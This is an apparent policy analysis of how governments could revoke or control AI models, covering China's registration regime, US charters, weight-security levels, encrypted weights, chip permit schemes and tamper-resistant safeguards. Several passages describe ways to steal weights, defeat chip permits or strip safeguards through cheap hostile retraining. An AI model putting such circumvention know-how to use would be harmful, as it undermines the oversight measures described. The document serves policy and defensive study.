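The safety assessment depends heavily on which questions the model refuses. Under test requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer. As OpenAI's worst-case study showed, a regulator can learn little about published weights from refusals.

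The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest official notice, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by October 31, 2026. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). China added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The totals are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

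China has also added rules around registration. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 1, 2025, and a national standard replaced the 2024 test requirements that November. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents before new rules on such services took effect. Both companies could do this centrally because they hosted the agents. The regulator's latest notice includes one newly filed service for humanlike interaction.

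China has also begun listing generative AI services that run on phones. *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports seven such filings in July and August. *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service etnet, reports three more in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun. If a model's weights are on the phone, closing the provider's servers does not disable it. The manufacturer could probably recall the model by removing it through a software update, but phones that stayed offline would keep it.

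The 2023 rules let the authorities order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The authorities also have wider powers, which they have used in a campaign against AI misuse that also targeted unregistered products. In June 2025, the regulator reported that the first stage of the campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. Every live app must display the name and number of the registered model or service it uses, so officials can trace which apps depend on a suspended one. U.S. House committees had no comparable record when they tried to find out who was using Chinese models.

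These powers affect most everyday use. According to *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by mid-2026, and general assistants and AI search engines were among the most popular applications.

An engineer in Chengdu who downloads an unregistered open-weight model and runs it at home offers no service to the public. The 2023 rules therefore don't require her to register, and officials have no registration to cancel. Other Chinese laws would still apply to anything illegal she did with the model's answers. Her employer could also use the model for internal work without registering. If the employer put it into a public chatbot, the chatbot would need registration, even though another company had made the model.

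The 2023 rules also do not seem to cover the publication of weights, because a download page supplies a file rather than generated content. Moonshot could therefore need permission to offer Kimi K3 as a chatbot in Beijing but not to put its weights online for the world. The export restrictions that China was reportedly considering in July 2026 would close that gap.

### What revocation would stop

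The table compares a Jayapal-style charter for a developer with registration of its public service in China. It assumes that the company obeys.

| Activity | Developer loses its US charter | Service loses its Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Stops in the United States | Continues |
| The developer's public service | Stops in the United States | Stops in mainland China |
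| The developer's internal use | Stops if the charter covers it | Continues |
| Other companies' apps that call the service | Lose access | Lose access |
| Other companies running their own copy | Continue, unless they need charters and lose them | Continue if they have their own registration |
| Private use of downloaded weights | Continues | Continues |

Revoking a charter would stop more than revoking a registration, because the developer could no longer train a successor. China's system is better suited to an open-weight model that many companies host, because each public service needs its own registration whether or not its operator developed the model. The European Commission has no such power over hosts.

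### Bankruptcy

A bankrupt developer's weights may be among its most valuable assets, and a bankruptcy court has to raise money for creditors. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe failed in 2025, the court approved a sale that included its customers' genetic data. A buyer of model weights might be abroad or hold no charter.

The regulator could not cancel a bankrupt company's charter just because the company had stopped paying its debts. In 2003, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not cancel a bankrupt phone company's radio licenses over missed payments for them. Agencies can still enforce safety rules against a bankrupt company, but only if it has violated them. The weights would still exist even if the charter ended.

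Congress could copy section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act and forbid any transfer of the weights without the regulator's consent. It could also provide for a receiver, as bank law does. When a national bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, takes control of it as receiver and manages or sells its assets. A receiver for a failed AI company could secure the weights before creditors sold them, but it would need money and skilled staff to guard the servers after the company's employees had left.

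House progressives drafted a resolution in October 2026 against bailing out large AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. If Congress refused a bailout without providing for a receiver, ordinary bankruptcy law would govern the sale of a failed developer's weights.

In China, a bankrupt company's registration would matter little once its service had closed. A buyer of its model weights could use them internally without registering, and would need a new registration only to offer a public service in mainland China.

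### Moving abroad and old releases

A developer that gave up its charter and moved from California to Singapore would lose its American customers but could keep training there. The US government's best chance to intervene would be before the weights left the country, when the Commerce Department could require an export license for a closed model by sending a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Officials would have to act quickly, because the weights could be abroad within hours.

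China's rules cover foreign companies that serve people in mainland China, and they let the authorities arrange to block those that don't comply. China's existing internet filtering makes blocking practical. But the registration rules would not cover a Chinese developer that moved abroad and served only people outside mainland China.

Revoking a developer's charter would not affect copies of weights it published years earlier. A charter requirement for hosting companies would let officials close some of the services still running an old model such as LLaMA.

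### The case that licensing cannot work

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the general case against licensing in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training became cheaper, smaller projects could build equally capable models, and officials would have to monitor more and more computers. They think a license only for models above a compute threshold, as OpenAI had proposed, might be more feasible but would gain "a few years of time" at most.

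Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 processors for 60 days, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated would cost less than $1 million. That is about 553,000 processor-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they cite, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, so their estimate requires a price near the bottom of the range. Even at the top of the range, no regulator could watch everyone who can spend that much.

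A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 400 times as many operations as Falcon did. The newer Nvidia H100 processor can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which perhaps 40% are useful in practice. The frontier run would therefore take about 2.9 million processor-days, or 32,000 processors working for 90 days. At Solaiman and colleagues' price of $25,000 each, buying those processors would cost about $800 million.

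The claim that malicious developers could ignore a license is weak for frontier models. A criminal group can't easily hide 32,000 processors, and governments know most of the companies that could assemble that many. An inspector could visit each of the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan count. The claim is much stronger for people who use or retrain weights that someone else has published, because they don't need a large data center.

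Kapoor and Narayanan's point about falling costs also holds after this comparison. They cite a measurement that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. If frontier language models improved at the same rate, a run that takes 32,000 processors today would take about 730 in seven years. Language models may improve at a different rate, and faster processors would reduce the number further. A license with a fixed capability threshold would then cover hundreds of small developers, while one whose threshold rose with the frontier would no longer cover abilities that are dangerous today. A delay of a few years could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software flaws or screen orders for dangerous DNA.

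The license would also have to apply in every country where developers can train models at this scale. A US charter would not have covered Moonshot's training of Kimi K3 in China, and Kapoor and Narayanan warned that monitoring would require an unprecedented level of international cooperation.

They also argue that licensing would concentrate the industry. If a few licensed companies supplied everyone's AI, one security flaw could affect thousands of products, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring model might be rejected everywhere. Those companies would also have great influence over what people could discuss with a chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Altman was asking for a license that his company could easily afford.

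How much this objection matters depends on who needs the license. A rule limited to the biggest spenders would fall on the companies that already dominate. Jayapal's charter would apply to small companies too. She wants to separate AI developers from the large technology platforms, but under her charter a start-up would need lawyers, safety staff and a government decision before its first sale. A university laboratory might face the same requirements, unless Congress defined "AI company" to exclude it.

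## Weights that run only on licensed hardware

Copies of a model's weights keep working after a regulator cancels a charter or registration, so some engineers want the copies to depend on something the regulator can withhold. A developer could encrypt its weights so that they run only inside particular chips, or chip makers could sell processors that halt unless a regulator keeps renewing a digital permit. Both ideas work much better while outsiders have no unencrypted copy, so the first problem to solve is theft.

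### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

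| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defense |
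| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies serving users; eight layers |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. One megabyte a second can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text, but at that speed a thief would need 16 days to copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

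A licensing agency could use RAND's security levels to specify how much protection it wants, though RAND says its lists of security measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. An agency worried about foreign intelligence services would want SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible" in 2024. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out initial requirements for AI data centers that would meet SL5. The levels are not meant for models that anyone can download.

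### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its own ASL-3 standard, which includes measures to protect weights against attackers who do not work for a state. It expected its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". That month Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's influence. Its stated aim was therefore somewhat lower than SL3, which covers insiders.

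Anthropic's policy of February 2026 reversed this. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's security must now protect against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and it names SL4.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that in April 2026 the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. The company reserves SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

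These are targets the companies set for themselves. OpenAI does not appear to have named a RAND level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that the laboratories' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops. Companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses, but a regulator could inspect their security in confidence, as the NRC inspects reactors.

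### Encrypted weights and protected chips

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key to decrypt them. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then usually copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read.

A developer could use it as follows:

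1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends out the file and keeps the key.
2. The customer's chip produces a report on its identity and software, and signs it with a secret built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and sends the key in a form that only that chip can open.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the model runs. Questions go in and answers come out, but the weights stay inside.

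The developer withdraws the model by not sending the key the next time the chip needs it. If the chip does not retain the key when it loses power, the customer can lose the use of the model at the next restart. The company that lent its weights to ten university laboratories could then end their access without relying on them to delete the weights. A regulator could order the company to stop issuing keys.

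RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights. But RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* is more doubtful about using such methods for models given to the public. It concludes that hardware locking, which ties a model to specific secure hardware, would at best suit niche uses. Small developers might be unable to afford the hardware, and people who adapt models use constantly changing software that somebody would have to certify.

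The paper also considers splitting a model between the user's machine and the developer's server. The developer could then stop the model by switching off the part on its server. But the two parts must exchange data for each piece of text, which slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

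### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing controls the chip instead of the model. The chip needs a small signed file to keep working, and engineers call that file a license. "Permit" is a better word here, because the file is an instruction to a machine and not a government permission in the legal sense. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design that chip makers could install through a firmware update, meaning a change to the chip's built-in software:

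1. **Request.** The owner sends the regulator the chip's unique identification number.
2. **Signature.** The regulator writes a permit for that chip with a serial number and an allowance, measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). It signs the permit with a private key.
3. **Check.** The chip uses a matching public key in its firmware to confirm that the regulator signed the permit. It also checks that the permit is for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
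4. **Counter.** The chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the permit twice, and subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. **Expiry.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit. If it has none, it refuses to compute.
6. **Renewal.** The owner asks for a new permit, which the regulator can grant or withhold.

The regulator can stop a chip without contacting it. This matters because a switch-off signal would not reach a chip that its owner kept offline or a smuggler hid.

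Suppose a company has 3,000 chips with 30-day permits and renews 100 permits each day. On March 1 the regulator stops renewing. About 100 chips then stop each day, and the last stops within 30 days. The average chip runs for another 15 days, so the company gets up to 45,000 more chip-days of work. If all 3,000 permits had the same renewal date, the chips would all stop on the same day, between March 1 and the end of the month.

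A large model might stop running well before the last chip does. If renewals end and the 20 accelerators needed for Kimi K3 have evenly spread renewal dates, the first stops within a day and a half, and the other 19 don't have enough memory to run the model. The owner would avoid this by giving all 20 the same renewal date or keeping spares.

If the regulator stopped renewing seven-day permits, the average chip would stop working after three and a half days. But a shorter permit leaves less time to repair a broken renewal system before legitimate users' chips stop working.

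The 30-day limit assumes that permits expire after a set time, but Petrie's permits allow a set amount of use. His sample permit allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use in about a week. An owner could store unused permits and use them months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof from the chip that it has used its old permits before they issue more. An owner can't save a permit already in use by turning the chip off, because in his design the chip then loses the remaining allowance.

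### From firmware to hardware

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a company could develop a first version of the design in three months and a more robust one in six. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had most of the security features it required. He thought the design could reach new and existing chips within a year, while a stronger version built into the hardware would take two to four years.

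No maker of AI accelerators appears to have announced such a system since. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes research on licensing AI chips as "nascent" and cites one commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a processor. This precedent shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with locked features, but an Intel customer has much less reason to break the lock than a government or company that has lost access to its AI chips.

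Firmware is also easier to attack than circuits, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would control an essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or data routing, and would require its own permit. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. He presents a design with calculations and does not report building a chip.

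*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends requiring chips to get periodic authorization, as a supplement to export controls. The aim is to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than to guarantee perfect security.

### Four conditions

Encrypted weights can be revoked only if no unencrypted copy has escaped. A single person who extracts the weights from a protected chip, or takes them from the developer's servers, can publish a file that needs no key. LLaMA leaked through one approved recipient, and encryption would have helped only if that person could not extract the weights.

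Chip permits could still limit the use of an escaped copy if enough chips require them. Suppose the world has a million accelerators as powerful as an H100 and 99.9% of them need permits. The other 1,000 could run 50 copies of Kimi K3, at 20 accelerators each, but would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Offline licensing is therefore far better at stopping someone from training a new frontier model than at stopping people from using one whose weights are public. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "pause button" for AI development that needs a lot of computing.

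The signing key must also stay secret, because anyone who steals it can issue unlimited permits. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several regulators to sign each permit. The chip maker's key needs the same protection, since a thief could use it to approve firmware that lacks the permit check.

Finally, the scheme works only if older chips, which lack licensing mechanisms, cannot run the model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without such mechanisms, so the stock of uncontrolled chips grows with every year of delay. A firmware update could add the mechanism to some of them, but someone running a banned model would not install it voluntarily. Petrie proposes that governments require the update or make it a condition of buying more chips. Neither measure would do much about small models such as gpt-oss-20b,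 because many home computers can run them and a permit system for data-center chips would not cover those computers.

The mechanism also has to withstand physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who fear discovery from those who don't. A company in California probably wouldn't cut into its chips, since an inspector might notice, but a hostile government with thousands of chips in its own laboratory could take apart as many as it needed.

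### Safeguards that resist removal

Developers of open-weight models could instead try to build safeguards that stay in every copy. These safeguards have to be in the weights, because users can leave out external filters. A regulator still could not revoke a copy, but it would have less reason to want to.

So far, such protection has been weak. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, researchers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile retraining, but when other teams test the best methods, the safeguards last only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

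Results are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better in some studies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 experiment found that removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to later learning that material than safeguards added after training did. *Open Technical Problems* reports that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.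 Filtering did little for gpt-oss, and the paper suggests that results depend on how developers filter. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic.

Filtering has two other weaknesses. A model that never learned a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it when a user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Some dangerous skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. For example, the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a network also helps its owner defend it.

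A licensing agency therefore couldn't accept a developer's assurance that its safeguards are permanent. It could require tests on retrained versions, with outside auditors given full access to the weights, as the November framework recommends. That would change current practice considerably. *Open Technical Problems*, published in March 2026, identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

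### Privacy, state power and open release

Offline licensing does not have to reveal what a chip is doing. In Petrie's 2024 design, the owner of a chip with no internet connection could request permits by email, and the regulator would need only the chip's number. But he says an application could also ask for the owner's name, the purpose and the location, which would give the government a register of who owns AI chips and why. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies may fear leaks of trade secrets, and officials with too much information and control could interfere with lawful business or personal freedom.

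*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware with open-source designs that would let a developer prove specific claims about its computing without exposing the rest. This would help most with international agreements, where there may be no inspector that every country trusts. It would not settle who decides what a chip may do.

A permit system also lets an official close a company by not answering a renewal request, because chip permits lapse unless the regulator renews them. The company might then have no order to appeal. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse unless the Commerce Department renewed it with new findings. A statute could require the regulator to renew chip permits unless it issued a written refusal that a court could review.

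Refusing a permit would also stop everything else running on the chip, since the permit does not depend on which model is running. Lutnick's June letter removed two of Anthropic's models and left the others available. If he had refused permits for the chips instead, hospitals and researchers using the same machines would also have lost access to unrelated software.

Requiring several regulators to sign would make it harder for one of them to approve a dangerous project or for a thief to forge permits. It would not prevent abusive refusals, because if six of nine regulators had to sign, any four could stop a company's chips by refusing. Countries that buy American chips would have to trust whoever held the keys, and those that saw the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in a single evening might prefer to buy elsewhere.

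If someone mistakenly destroyed every copy of the signing key, chips that depended on it would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

Encrypted weights would keep some of the benefits of open models, such as privacy for a hospital's records. But the hospital's engineers could not examine or freely retrain the weights, and they would lose the model if the developer stopped issuing keys. *Open Technical Problems* does not count releasing weights this way as open-weight release, because users cannot run the full model independently. It suggests locking weights to hardware only as a possible stage before publication, when a developer could still withdraw the model.
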